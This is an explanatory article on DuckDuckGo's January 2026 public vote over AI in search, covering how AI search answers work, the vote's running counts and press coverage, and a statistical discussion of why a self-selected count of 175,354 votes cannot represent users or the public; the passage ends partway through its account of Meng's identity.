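# DuckDuckGo's January 2026 public vote on AI in search

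## AI answers in search before the vote

An AI answer is text that a language model writes in response to a search, shown above or among the links on the results page. Language models, which also power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Google, by far the largest search engine, brought AI answers to ordinary search in the United States in May 2024. DuckDuckGo, a much smaller competitor known for privacy, had offered a version of them since 2023. By January 2026, when DuckDuckGo asked the public to vote for or against AI in search, it gave users several ways to switch off its AI answers, while Google offered no way to switch off its own.

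### How an AI answer is made

When someone enters an ordinary query, the search engine's software first estimates whether an AI answer would improve on the usual results. Google shows one only when its systems predict that it will add something, and often shows none, according to Google's guide for website owners, *AI features and your website*.

If the estimate is favourable, the software looks for relevant pages, which may take more than one search. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model generates related queries, such as ones about the best herbicides and removing weeds without chemicals, and the search engine runs them all at once. Google calls this "query fan-out".

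The language model then writes a summary using information from the retrieved pages. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. It gives the model newly retrieved pages to work from because what the model learned in training may be out of date or wrong. The search engine shows the summary on the results page with links to supporting pages so that readers can check it.

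An AI answer can be wrong because the search finds a bad page or because the model summarizes a good one incorrectly. Soon after the 2024 launch, Google's AI answers told users to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. The advice about rocks came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the company has since worked to keep misleading or satirical content out of the answers, and to show fewer of them where the web has little reliable information. Errors continued, and in January 2026, days before the vote, Google removed some AI answers on health searches after an investigation by the British newspaper The Guardian.

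When a search engine returns a list of links, it ranks the pages and shows a title and a short extract for each, and the searcher decides which to open and which to believe. To produce an AI answer, the software selects and combines material from source pages into a new text that may not appear on any of them. This saves time when the answer is right, but if it is wrong, a reader who stops at the summary does not see the page that would have revealed the error.

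AI answers in search differ from chatbots mostly in how people encounter them. People open a chatbot on purpose and converse with it, and it may reply from its training without looking anything up. An AI answer appears after an ordinary search, whether or not the person wanted one, so people who dislike AI answers need a setting, a filter or another search engine to avoid them.

### Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode

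Google calls its AI answers AI Overviews and usually puts them at the top of the page. It launched them in the United States on 14 May 2024, after a year of trials with volunteers, and had extended them to more than 100 countries by the end of October. 9to5Google (2024), a news site that covers Google, noted on launch day that they pushed the ordinary links down the page and sometimes out of view. According to Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*, more than a billion people were using AI Overviews by March 2025. Google did not define "using", and because AI Overviews appear without being requested, they will reach many people who would not have chosen them.

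Google's head of search, Reid (2025), wrote in *AI in Search* that people with AI Overviews were happier with their results and searched more often. She reported that the feature raised Google usage in the United States and India by over 10% for the kinds of query that trigger it. The figure comes from an internal experiment, run from September 2024 to the end of April 2025, in which Google showed AI Overviews to one group of users and withheld them from another. This design is good for detecting a change in behaviour, but it gives weaker evidence of approval, since people may search again because the first answer helped them or because it did not.

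AI Mode is Google's conversational search, which replaces the list of links with an AI answer. Users can ask follow-up questions, and the system keeps the context of earlier ones. Google introduced it on 5 March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, saying that its heaviest users wanted AI answers to more of their searches. On 20 May, Reid announced its release to everyone in the United States as a separate tab in Search. It reached Britain on 28 July (Budaraju, 2025, *Introducing AI Mode in the UK*).

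People could avoid AI Mode by not clicking on it, as long as it remained a tab, but AI Overviews were harder to avoid. On its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google classes them as a core feature of Search, like the panels of facts that accompany some results, and tells users that they cannot turn such features off. The page included this rule in December 2024 and still did in June 2026, so it also applied at the time of the vote.

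Google instead offered the Web filter, which it announced on the day AI Overviews launched. The filter shows only text links, so it removes AI Overviews along with everything else that is not a text link. The help page describes "Web" as an option to select after making a search, not as a lasting preference.

### DuckDuckGo's business and users

Gabriel Weinberg founded DuckDuckGo in Pennsylvania in 2008 and still runs it. The company makes a search engine and a web browser, and says it employs more than 335 people. It does not keep a history of what its users search for. Most of its revenue comes from advertising, according to DuckDuckGo's *Private ads on our search engine*. It matches each ad to the search results page and builds no profile of the user. A search for cars, for example, brings up ads for cars. Microsoft's advertising network manages most of the ad clicks. DuckDuckGo reports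 that it has made a profit on this model since 2014.

The company also sells a subscription that includes access to more advanced AI models, help with identity theft, and a VPN, which hides a user's internet address from websites. DuckDuckGo therefore earns money from people who want AI as well as from people who use it to get away from Google.

DuckDuckGo is very small compared with Google. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that handles traffic for millions of websites, found that Google sent nearly 90% of the visits those sites received from search engines worldwide in 2025, while DuckDuckGo sent 1.2%. DuckDuckGo does better in the United States, where it was the third most used search engine in December 2025 and the second on mobile devices, according to Cloudflare data reported in Tom's Guide's *Traffic triples to DuckDuckGo ‘No AI’ Search*.

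These shares measure clicks on links rather than searches. Cloudflare's *Search Engine Referral Report for 2025 Q4* assumes that people click equally often per visit on every search engine. AI answers make that assumption somewhat less reliable, because a person who finds the answer on the results page may not click on any link. The gap between the two companies is far too wide for this to change the overall comparison.

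DuckDuckGo's user base is still large in absolute terms. The company says it handles 3 billion searches a month, and it tells advertisers that it has over 30 million users in the United States and over 100 million worldwide. The user numbers are presumably estimates, because the company records so little about individuals.

These people came to DuckDuckGo mainly for privacy. The company began to set itself apart on privacy in 2010, and it grew after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in 2013 and again after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data in 2018. TechSpot, a technology news site, describes DuckDuckGo's users as people who care about privacy. Many of them had already replaced their device's default search engine.

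### Search Assist, Duck.ai and their settings

DuckDuckGo says its AI features should be private, useful and optional. It highlighted this rule in *Private, Useful, and Optional AI* in March 2025, when its two AI products left their test phase. The same rule was on its help pages on 15 January 2026, the day before voting began. A week earlier, DuckDuckGo was also telling users that it recognised "not everyone wants AI in their lives right now".

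One of the two products, Duck.ai, is a chat service that passes users' questions to models from other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. DuckDuckGo replaces the user's IP address with its own, so the request appears to come from DuckDuckGo. When the service left its test phase, DuckDuckGo said its agreements with these companies required them to delete any saved chats within 30 days, and that neither they nor DuckDuckGo would train models on the chats. Duck.ai needs no account and is free up to a daily limit. People can reach it at its own web address or through icons in DuckDuckGo's search pages and browser.

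The other product, Search Assist, is DuckDuckGo's counterpart to AI Overviews. Weinberg and Ewa Sobula, who works on the product, discussed it on 7 January 2026 in an episode of the company's podcast, *Duck Tales* (2026). Weinberg said work began as soon as ChatGPT appeared. For years DuckDuckGo had shown the opening of a Wikipedia article above some results, and users had asked for the answer itself. A language model could find the paragraph that answered the question and extract it. The feature started in 2023 under the name DuckAssist, with Wikipedia as its main source, and later drew on the wider web.

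By the time of the podcast, Sobula said, Search Assist appeared on roughly a quarter of searches. At 3 billion searches a month, that would be about 25 million AI answers a day. Search Assist had grown quickly. In March 2025, the company promised people who chose to see answers often that they would get them on just over 20% of searches. Nearly all the answers were in English. Some had begun to appear in Italian, lower down the page, and the company planned to add Spanish, Dutch, French and German.

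DuckDuckGo keeps its AI answers short. In *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google’s AI Overviews*, Weinberg says that they are usually two sentences long and always show their sources, of which there are usually two. He argues that a shorter text gives the model less room to make things up and keeps the other results within easy reach. His argument is plausible, but he gives no error rates for either company. On the podcast, Sobula called the share of incorrect answers "really low", also without a number, and said that staff check large sets of answers by hand. A "More" button generates a fuller answer from scratch. The AI answer appears at the top only if the software rates it above the other results; otherwise it appears further down or not at all. Publishers can keep their pages out of Search Assist and still appear in DuckDuckGo's ordinary results.

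She also said that users liked the feature and called it one of the highest rated parts of DuckDuckGo's search. In his post, Weinberg had called it the highest rated. Neither published the ratings. Because DuckDuckGo does not track its users, it relies heavily on comments and on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. These ratings come only from people who see the answers, which excludes anyone who has switched Search Assist off. A thumbs-up also applies only to a particular answer, and someone who finds one summary helpful may still prefer a search engine without summaries.

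Search Assist was on by default. DuckDuckGo's help page lists four frequencies for it: often, sometimes (the default), on-demand and never. Digital Trends reported when the product left its test phase that "sometimes" shows an AI answer only when it is highly relevant, and "on-demand" only when the user clicks the Assist button. "Never" turns the feature off. Duck.ai has a separate switch, so a person who wanted no AI at all had to turn off both.

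Instead of changing the settings, users could bookmark noai.duckduckgo.com, the No AI page, which offers DuckDuckGo's ordinary search with all AI features off and tries to filter out AI-generated images. Dataconomy (2025), a technology news site, described the page on 21 July 2025, months before the vote, in an article about DuckDuckGo's new image filter. The filter is based on public blocklists that volunteers help to maintain. DuckDuckGo warns that the lists are incomplete, so some AI-generated images still get through.

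## The vote of 16 to 26 January 2026

In January 2026 DuckDuckGo held a public vote on whether people wanted AI or no AI, a choice its settings already gave users. The voting page was open to anyone on the web from 16 to 26 January, and 90% of the 175,354 votes were for No AI. The result was not binding. After voting closed, DuckDuckGo still stated on the page that its AI was optional, whichever way visitors had voted.

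### Origin and purpose

Two of the employees behind the campaign discussed it on DuckDuckGo's podcast on 21 January, while voting was still open. Kamyl Bazbaz, the company's senior vice-president for communications and policy, interviewed Mary McGee, a senior brand director. McGee traced the idea to the summer of 2025, when DuckDuckGo opened its No AI page. She said people were using the page and talking about it, and staff saw a gap between what users wanted and what technology companies were releasing. Every email about a new product seemed to announce an AI feature, she said, and none explained how to turn it off.

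Before they had decided on a vote, the staff began redesigning the No AI page and building a counterpart for people who like AI, yesai.duckduckgo.com. Each page had a large "no" or "yes" on it so that visitors could tell which version they were using. In his post for the official launch, *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question*, Weinberg explained that the yes page sets Search Assist to "often", features Duck.ai on the homepage and leaves the filter for AI-generated images off. Both pages were ready when the vote launched, although TechSpot's *Nine out of ten DuckDuckGo users don't want AI* presents them as the company's response to the result.

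McGee said DuckDuckGo held the vote to help make the case that people, including those who love AI, should have a choice about it. In its Reddit announcement, which Cyber Daily's *DuckDuckGo asks, and the people answer* (2026) quotes at length, the company told readers that any answer would help to show "that optionality matters". On this reasoning, a Yes vote served the campaign as well as a No vote did, and McGee said the point had never been for either side to win.

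This reasoning is flawed because the page gave voters no way to say whether AI should be optional. Someone could have voted Yes while being content with AI that nobody could turn off, or voted No because they wanted it withdrawn from everyone, so neither vote by itself is evidence of support for optional AI.

The company also had a commercial interest in the subject. Bazbaz said the campaign felt like something only DuckDuckGo could do, since Google gave its users no easy way to turn AI off. After voting, visitors saw a link to a DuckDuckGo product: the No AI page for those who voted No, and the yes page, with its link to Duck.ai, for those who voted Yes. McGee said the company could ask the question because it could help people on either side.

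Weinberg gave a less neutral reason for the vote on the 18 March episode of DuckDuckGo's podcast. He said that people worried about AI had not had much of a voice, and that the vote was partly an attempt to give them one. That fits McGee's remark that a large group of people who wanted to opt out were "just getting ignored right now".

DuckDuckGo publicised the vote with billboards, which McGee mentioned only in passing, and posts on its social media accounts. Some online creators also took part and shared their own views. The company ran a separate poll on X with the same choice, in which 85% of voters picked No, according to Barchart's *Yes or No AI*, an article for investors.

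### An early start and a running count

DuckDuckGo had planned to open the vote on Monday 19 January. On Friday 16 January, staff put the redesigned No AI page online to test, among other things, how a link to it would look when shared on social media. The page included a hidden link to the vote, which appeared when a visitor moved the pointer over the large logo. Somebody found it and posted it on Bluesky, a social network, and by McGee's account about 10,000 people had voted within an hour or two.

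The link also reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In the copy of that discussion on frontpage, which mirrors Hacker News, a user named kbazbaz replied for DuckDuckGo, "whoops, you found this early!" He added that the launch was on Monday and that there would be more to say then. Bazbaz said the count had reached almost 50,000 by Monday without any promotion by the company. That is more than a quarter of the final total.

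These early voters had not seen the company's posts or Weinberg's explanation. McGee said she would not have changed how it happened, because people had taken up the argument about choice on their own. But most of them had reached the ballot from a search page made for people avoiding AI, or from a link shared by someone who had visited that page.

The early start is also why reports disagree about when the vote began. DuckDuckGo's closing page counts from Friday 16 January, when the first votes came in. Weinberg posted on Monday 19 January that the vote had "officially launched". On the podcast, Bazbaz said it launched "this past Friday", while McGee said Monday. *DuckDuckGo’s “Yes or No AI” Survey Campaign*, by the search marketer Youngblood, dates the start to 23 January, but that was the day he began tracking the count.

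The closing page itself gave the dates, the total and the two percentages. On Feedbagel, a site that collects news feeds, audience_mem (2026), in *DuckDuckGo's Public Vote Shows 90% Opposition to AI Integration in Search*, quoted those lines. Together with the figures that others noted along the way, they give this record:

| Date | Votes | Share for No AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 16 January, within an hour or two | about 10,000 | not given | DuckDuckGo |
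| Monday 19 January, official launch | almost 50,000 | not given | DuckDuckGo |
| 21 January, Australian date | 61,487 | 93% | Cyber Daily |
| Wednesday 21 January | over 85,000 | 93% | DuckDuckGo |
| 22 January | over 110,000 | over 90% | Barchart |
| Friday 23 January, 10 pm US Central time | 157,927 | 90% | Youngblood |
| Monday 26 January, close | 175,354 | 90% | audience_mem |

The two counts for 21 January probably differ because of time zones. Australia is most of a day ahead of the United States, so an Australian journalist writing on the 21st could easily have seen an earlier total than Bazbaz did.

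Voting was heaviest in the middle of that week. About 73,000 votes, more than 40% of the total, came in between the podcast recording on Wednesday and Youngblood's first reading on Friday night. Voting then slowed. Youngblood found only 1,087 more votes three hours later, and about 16,000 came in over the whole remaining period before the close.

The share for No AI fell as the count grew. McGee said it had been about 93% more or less from the beginning, with the two lines on the company's graph running in parallel. Readers of the early Hacker News discussion saw a split of 96% to 4%, and the final result was 90% to 10%. The later voters must therefore have been somewhat less opposed to AI. If 93% of the first 85,000 voters chose No, they cast about 79,000 No votes. The final result implies about 158,000 No votes in all, so the last 90,000 voters cast another 79,000, or roughly 87% of their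 votes. The published percentages are rounded, so this estimate could be off by a point or so.

In March, Weinberg recalled the result as "like 85-15, something like that", which was less lopsided than the actual vote. He may have been thinking of the poll on X, which came out at 85%.

### The question and its two answers

The voting page showed a short question and two buttons. A Hacker News user who posted the page for a second discussion the following week gave the title as "Are You YES AI or No AI?", and Weinberg gave his post almost the same title. A line on the page for undecided visitors read, "Not sure yet? That's okay — vote anyway!"

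Neither the question nor the answers mentioned search, but Barchart wrote that DuckDuckGo had asked whether people wanted AI in search, and other outlets reported the result the same way. Some voters will have understood it that way too, especially those who came from DuckDuckGo's search pages. Others had less context, because the official address, voteyesornoai.com, did not contain the company's name. One participant in the second discussion realised only after voting that DuckDuckGo was behind the vote.

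Several people who saw the page could not tell what they were being asked. In the earlier discussion on frontpage, one wondered whether No AI meant that nobody should ever use or offer generative AI, and whether Yes AI meant using it for everything all the time. He concluded that nobody could interpret the results. Another reader wanted AI to write small pieces of code for him but not to have free access to the files on his computer. A user who disagreed with both thought that they were taking the vote too seriously, that it was a bit of fun deliberately put in emotional terms, and that people should answer however they liked.

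The distinction between AI in general and AI in search matters because people can hold opposite views on the two. *Duckduckgo poll shows that people against AI* (jarvis, 2026), a thread on the forum of the online privacy website Privacy Guides, includes a reply from a user called Tux, who supported AI as a technology but opposed it in browsers and search engines. He used it for coding and research when he chose to. Tux would have had to vote Yes on the question as written and No on the question that much of the press reported. A commenter in the second Hacker News discussion opposed AI that replaces artists but approved of nearly everything else, so a No vote from him would not have shown what he thought of DuckDuckGo's search summaries.

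Another difficulty was that the vote had only two answers, with no equivalent of Search Assist's "on-demand" setting for people who want an AI answer only when they ask for one. One member of the Privacy Guides forum said he had voted for AI, but he liked a search engine that gave him an AI answer only if he typed a question mark after his query, and he did not want AI in WhatsApp. In the second discussion on frontpage, a programmer who used AI every day said he had voted No because it was closer to his habits. He supposed that many people in the middle had done the same and that this had inflated the No vote. That is possible, but these two men held fairly similar views and voted differently, and nobody counted how many others were in their position.

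The company's Reddit announcement may also have tilted the answers. The company opened by asking whether anyone had given readers a choice about AI, then said that AI could feel built for a future that was not theirs. It acknowledged that some people wanted AI but gave them no comparable reason to vote Yes. A pollster would avoid presenting a grievance just before asking for an opinion. One Hacker News user called the vote "effectively a push poll", meaning a poll designed more to sway people than to find out what they think. However, the announcement cannot explain much of the result, because the people who voted before the launch had not read it and were at least as strongly for No as those who voted later.

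McGee answered the complaint about simplicity on the podcast. She said the simple question did not have simple answers, and people might well be "yes for some things and no for other things". DuckDuckGo hoped they would explain on social media what their yes or no meant, as the creators taking part were already doing. Weinberg conceded in March that the choice was binary and described the vote as a "finger in the air", a way for people to say roughly which side they were on.

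This is a fair defence of the vote as a way to start a conversation. It did start one, and the replies on Hacker News and Privacy Guides are full of the qualifications McGee was hoping for. But those qualifications stayed in the comment threads, while the total on the voting page spread more widely. That total counted both a daily AI user with reservations and a person who wanted AI banned as No votes.

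### Repeat votes and the tally by place

Neither DuckDuckGo's public statements about the vote nor the press reports on it mention anything that stopped people from voting twice. A user in the second discussion on frontpage claimed that cheating was extremely easy and that one person with a simple script could vote thousands of times, but he did not show that he or anyone else had tried it. Another user looked for tracking cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise it later, and found none.

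Websites usually limit people to one vote each by leaving a cookie, recording the visitor's internet address or requiring an account, all of which make voters easier to identify. DuckDuckGo had promised an anonymous tally, and a company representative later said it had run the vote without tracking, according to TechSpot. It may still have used some light protection against repeat voting that it did not describe. It is therefore safest to treat 175,354 as the number of votes, which may be larger than the number of voters.

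Repeat voting would have changed the percentages only if one side did it at a higher rate than the other. The No side had 90% of the votes, so if all of the roughly 17,500 Yes votes were genuine, more than 140,000 No votes would have to be duplicates for the two sides to be level. Nobody has offered evidence of duplication on that scale.

Weinberg wrote that the page would tally votes by country and US state, so DuckDuckGo must have had at least a rough location for each vote. It does not appear to have published that breakdown in its final results. The closing lines that audience_mem quoted contain only the overall total and the two percentages, and McGee and Bazbaz gave no figures for particular places on the podcast. Only the company therefore knows how many votes came from the United States and whether Yes AI was ahead in any country or state.

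## Who voted, and how the result was reported

Nobody knows how many of the voters used DuckDuckGo, though many press reports said that 90% of its users had rejected AI. According to TechSpot, a company representative confirmed that the vote was open to the whole web and ran without tracking, which left no practical way to separate DuckDuckGo users from everyone else. In March, Weinberg said that the vote had spread among people opposed to AI, and that the company's users were split about evenly.

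### Press coverage

In his launch post, Weinberg called the poll a "live public vote", and the closing page gave the number of votes without describing the voters. DuckDuckGo had not presented it as a survey of its users, but reporters tended to describe it as one. On 21 January, Cyber Daily wrote that DuckDuckGo was running the poll to see whether its users were interested in AI-powered search, and that they were not. The next day, Barchart wrote that the company had been "surveying its users". After the final count, TweakTown reported in the headline of *'AI should be a choice. Here's where you stand'* that 90% of DuckDuckGo users had voted no.

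TechSpot makes the mistake in its headline, which is about nine out of ten DuckDuckGo users, and in its text, where it says the company created the voting page for its "user base". Further down, it corrects this with the representative's statement and warns that many voters probably disliked AI tools already.

Some writers extended the result well beyond DuckDuckGo. Youngblood put "90% of Consumers" in his headline, although his summary said only that a significant portion of consumers were not enthusiastic about AI. Search Engine World's *It’s Official, Users HATE AI Search! 90% Want to Turn it Off* exaggerated the most. It described the voters as "nearly 200,000 DDG users", which added almost 25,000 to the count and treated every vote as a different DuckDuckGo user. Its headline didn't mention DuckDuckGo, so the result seemed to apply to everyone who uses a search engine.

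Besides adding search to the question, reporters exaggerated what the voters had rejected. TechSpot wrote that 90% of participants did not want to deal with "any AI features at all", a stronger position than many No voters held, judging by the online discussions. Below its headline, TweakTown called the version of DuckDuckGo without AI "overwhelmingly the most popular flavor" of the search engine, but the vote did not measure which version people use. On DuckDuckGo's podcast in March, Weinberg said only that the No AI page had seen "a decent uptake".

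On Feedbagel, audience_mem posted a more careful summary, which called the poll a public vote and referred to "participants", not users. But audience_mem still added "search" to the headline and gave 175,354 as the number of participants, when DuckDuckGo had counted votes.

Several outlets used the result as evidence in larger arguments. Barchart asked what it meant for AI stocks and suggested that consumers might be turning against the technology, though it expected AI to stay. FindArticles, in a passage included in Search Engine World's roundup of coverage, said DuckDuckGo's results supported Pew Research Center's findings "with hard numbers". But Pew surveys Americans selected to represent the population, while DuckDuckGo counted anyone who came to vote. The vote's large, exact total may have made it look like the firmer evidence.

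### Weinberg's account in March

Weinberg discussed the voters on the podcast episode of 18 March, seven weeks after the vote closed. His guest was Zac Pappis, who leads the company's research on current and potential customers. Weinberg said the poll "really wasn't to our users" and had gone "viral in the No AI community". He put the overall result at about 85-15, not 90-10, but said the split was "more like 50-50" when "you polled our actual users on like a platform".

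His explanation was that few companies speak to people who dislike AI, so when DuckDuckGo did, they took up the vote and spread it. People who like AI, he said, hear from every other technology company and had little reason to vote. Pappis agreed, saying the world was already changing in their favor.

Weinberg called this a theory and gave no figures on where the voters came from. The theory fits the start of the vote well, since most of the first voters came from the No AI page or from links its visitors had shared.

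The 50-50 figure is harder to assess because Weinberg did not name the platform or say how many people answered, when they answered or what the question was. The published transcript is unedited and carries a warning about possible errors. He may have used "on like a platform" to mean "on-platform", business jargon for inside a company's own product. If so, DuckDuckGo may have asked people on its search pages or in its browser. He could also have meant a commercial survey service that finds people who say they use DuckDuckGo. He probably did not mean X, where 85% voted No in the company's poll.

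A poll on the ordinary search page would miss users who had moved to the No AI page, so it would understate opposition to AI. A survey service would include them but would rely on people to report correctly which search engine they use.

An even split suits DuckDuckGo, which builds AI features for some users and lets others turn them off. But Weinberg was undercutting the most quoted result of his own campaign, which makes his remark easier to believe. It also fits what Bazbaz said on DuckDuckGo's January podcast, when the vote stood at 93% No. He said the company's surveys and other research showed that Search Assist improved the search experience, and he found it interesting that DuckDuckGo could get good feedback on an AI feature and also excite people by offering a version without it.

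If the DuckDuckGo users who took part in the public vote also split evenly, they cast at most about a fifth of the votes. Yes AI received about 17,500 votes. Even if users cast all of those, an equal number for No would bring their total to only 35,000. People who did not use DuckDuckGo would have cast the rest, at least four-fifths of the count.

But the users who voted may not have been typical of all users. Those who disliked AI probably had more reason to vote, so users could have cast far more than a fifth of the votes. Weinberg's figure therefore cannot be used to work out how many voters were users. It is still evidence against the headlines, because if about half of DuckDuckGo's users favoured AI, the reports that 90% of them opposed it were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

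An even split would still mean that half the users of a search engine that shows AI answers by default had chosen No AI. Pappis guessed that most people fall somewhere in the middle, finding AI useful for some things and unwelcome for others. If he is right, many users may have only slightly preferred the answer they gave, so an even split would not necessarily mean that they formed two opposed camps.

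### The poll on X and the later voters

Barchart reported that 85% voted No in DuckDuckGo's poll on X, but did not say how many people voted or how long the poll ran. The poll is useful mainly as a check on repeat voting in the website vote. X accepts one vote per account in each poll, so voting many times takes more effort there than on an open web page. The similar result on X makes it less likely that duplicate votes produced the large No majority on the website.

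It is much weaker evidence about the public. The same company asked about the same choice at about the same time, and its followers were the people most likely to see the post. If opponents of AI were more eager to vote on the website, they were probably more eager to vote on X too. Both polls counted whoever decided to take part, although Search Engine World told its readers that the website vote was more than just a poll on Twitter (now X).

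The running count on the website gives some idea of how the vote spread. The published percentage covers every vote since the start, so it changes slowly even when new voters differ considerably from earlier ones.

If No had 93% of the first 85,000 votes and 89% of the first 150,000, its count would have risen from about 79,000 to 133,500. No would then have received about 54,500 of the 65,000 votes in between, or 84%. Because both percentages are rounded to whole numbers, the true figure could be anywhere from 82% to 86%. A four-point fall in the overall No share would thus mean that the later voters were about nine points less likely to choose No than the earlier ones.

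The first pair of numbers comes from DuckDuckGo's podcast of 21 January, and the second is illustrative. On the night of 23 January, Youngblood recorded 157,927 votes, with 90% voting No. The same calculation with this published count gives a No share of 85% to 88% for votes cast between the podcast and that reading.

Either way, the vote seems to have begun among people strongly opposed to AI and then reached a somewhat more mixed group. Publicity may explain this, since the fall from 93% came after the Wednesday, as more news sites reported the vote. Some of their readers would have had no connection with the No AI page or the people who first shared it. Supporters of AI may instead have come to vote because they saw how far behind they were. It is not possible to tell from the totals which explanation is right.

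The change was also fairly small. Even after billboards, social media posts and several days of press coverage, well over four in five new voters chose No. If DuckDuckGo's users were evenly split, the later voters were still far from representative of them.

### Why the votes leaned towards No

TweakTown put the result down to DuckDuckGo users' concern for privacy, which makes them suspicious of what an AI system might do with their data. The writer thought the results would probably be quite different if Google asked its own users.

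This explanation is reasonable, since people who chose a search engine for its privacy are likely to be warier than most of a new feature that processes their questions. But it depends on the voters being mostly DuckDuckGo users, which nobody has established. And if DuckDuckGo's users are about evenly split, as Weinberg says, their concern for privacy cannot by itself explain a result of 90% to 10%.

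Opinion was mixed even on the forum of Privacy Guides, whose members share a concern for privacy. jarvis, who started the thread, opposed AI because it produced so much poor-quality material and had raised prices for consumers, reasons that have little to do with privacy. The writer of another post condemned AI services that run on a company's servers as intrusive, but was willing to use a model on his own computer to translate text and correct mistakes. The member who had voted for AI also kept sensitive material on his own machines and analysed it there with smaller models. Another member thought it "a bit stupid to hate ALL AI" and compared it to hating electricity.

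Concern for privacy thus leads some people to avoid AI and others to look for a private way to use it, which DuckDuckGo offers with Duck.ai. Privacy may have affected the result more by influencing who voted. People who disliked AI and had already found the No AI page were well placed to see the vote when it opened, and they had a grievance few companies had asked them about.

The vote may also have leaned towards No partly because some people who like AI didn't take part. They may now ask ChatGPT questions they once typed into a search engine, which would make them less likely to visit a search page, follow a search company's posts or care what it does with its results. If many people have made this switch, any vote held by a search engine will tend to lean towards No, and a vote among Google's users might resemble DuckDuckGo's more than TweakTown supposed.

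There is some evidence that AI tools are replacing visits to other sites. SIDN, which runs the Netherlands' .nl internet domain, surveyed members of its panel in 2026. According to SIDN's *AI tools used for more and more searching and browsing activity*, 57% of respondents said they were visiting websites and using apps less than they had a year earlier because they were using AI tools instead. Many panel members had backgrounds in information technology, and the sites they were visiting less were mainly for software developers, such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

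This supports the idea only in part. SIDN asked about websites and apps in general, so a respondent could have given up Stack Overflow but not a search engine. The panel also has a technical background, so it represents the general public poorly, although it may be closer to the Hacker News readers who found the vote early.

Chatbot users would not necessarily vote Yes, either. Someone who already has a favourite chatbot may see no need for another AI system in the search results, and at least one programmer on Hacker News who used AI every day voted No. Weinberg's 50-50 figure does not show how much departures to chatbots affected the result, because a poll of current users would also have missed people who had stopped using DuckDuckGo.

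## What a count of 175,354 volunteers can show

If DuckDuckGo's users were split about evenly, as Weinberg said, the public vote was off by 40 percentage points. That is a very large error for a count of 175,354 votes, when national polls often rely on about 1,000 people. But a large sample reduces only the error that comes from chance in picking respondents. DuckDuckGo's voters volunteered, and if people on one side are much more likely to volunteer, collecting more votes does not correct the result.

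### The margin of error

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error with their results. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the margin at the 95% level is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a random sample of 175,354 people in which 90% gave the same answer, the margin of error would be 0.14 percentage points. This means that about 95% of random samples of that size would give a result within 0.14 points of the true figure. For a random sample of 1,000 people with the same result, the margin would be 1.9 points.

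The formula works because a pollster who picks names at random from a full list of the population is as likely to pick any one opponent of AI as any one supporter. The sample can then differ from the population only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the sample grows. DuckDuckGo had no such list. Its voters came across the page or followed a shared link, and then chose to vote, so the margin of 0.14 points does not apply.

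Ordinary polls have a milder form of the same problem, because many of the people pollsters select never answer. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that published margins of error leave this out. They propose a "total margin of error", based on the worst case, that covers both chance and errors such as nonresponse.

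Suppose every vote in the DuckDuckGo poll came from a different adult in the United States, which has roughly 260 million adults. The true share of adults who favoured No could then be anywhere from 0.06%, if only the No voters favoured it, to 99.99%, if everyone except the Yes voters did. Any estimate between those limits depends on an assumption about the people who did not vote.

### How unequal voting rates change the result

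A simple model shows what such an assumption involves. Suppose that a share p of a population favours No, and that No supporters are r times as likely to vote as Yes supporters. The odds in the count, meaning the number of No votes for each Yes vote, are then:

observed odds = r × p / (1 − p)

DuckDuckGo's vote was 90% No to 10% Yes, or 9 to 1. If the population were evenly divided, people who favoured No would have to have been 9 times as likely to vote as people who favoured Yes to produce that result. If only 30% of the population favoured No, they would have to have been 21 times as likely to vote, and if 75% did, 3 times as likely.

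A ninefold difference in turnout between the two sides can easily occur when hardly anyone votes. If 10 million people could have taken part, half of them on each side, the roughly 157,800 No votes would represent 3.2% of the opponents of AI, and the 17,500 Yes votes 0.35% of the supporters. At least 96% of each group would have stayed away, and the result would still be 90% to 10%. Such a gap is much harder to produce in an election with high turnout. If 60% of one side voted, turnout on the other side would have to fall below 7%.

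The ratio also combines several differences between the two sides. Opponents of AI may have been more likely to hear about the vote, and more likely to vote once they had heard. If they were three times as likely to do each, the combined ratio would be 9. The first difference is very plausible because the link first appeared on a page for people avoiding AI. Weinberg's theory that supporters had little reason to vote would help explain the second. Repeat voting would also change the ratio if it was more common on one side.

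The ratio was probably not constant during the vote. The early split that Hacker News readers saw, 96% to 4%, gives odds of 24 to 1, while the company's poll on X, at 85% to 15%, gives less than 6 to 1. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within days, so a more likely cause is how people reached each ballot. Even if 75% of the population favoured No, people on that side would have needed to be 8 times as likely to vote as those on the other side to produce the early split.

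The count gives only the observed odds, but the model has two unknowns, p and r. Someone who finds a ratio of 3 more believable than 21 may conclude from the vote that most people favour No. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a judgement about how people behave, which the votes cannot confirm.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a more general formula. He was trying to answer a question that a government agency might ask: whether to trust a small random survey or a huge set of records that nobody had sampled. His identity applies to any average taken from part of a population:

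error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The terms have the following meanings for the DuckDuckGo vote:

- The error is the No share in the count minus the No share in the population.
- f is the fraction of the population that voted. The term √((1 − f) / f) is zero if everybody votes and grows as the fraction gets smaller.
- σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, a measure of how divided people are. With No counted as 1 and Yes as 0, it equals √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split and 0 when everybody agrees.
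- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between voting and favouring No. It is zero if both sides vote at the same rate and positive if No supporters vote at a higher rate. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

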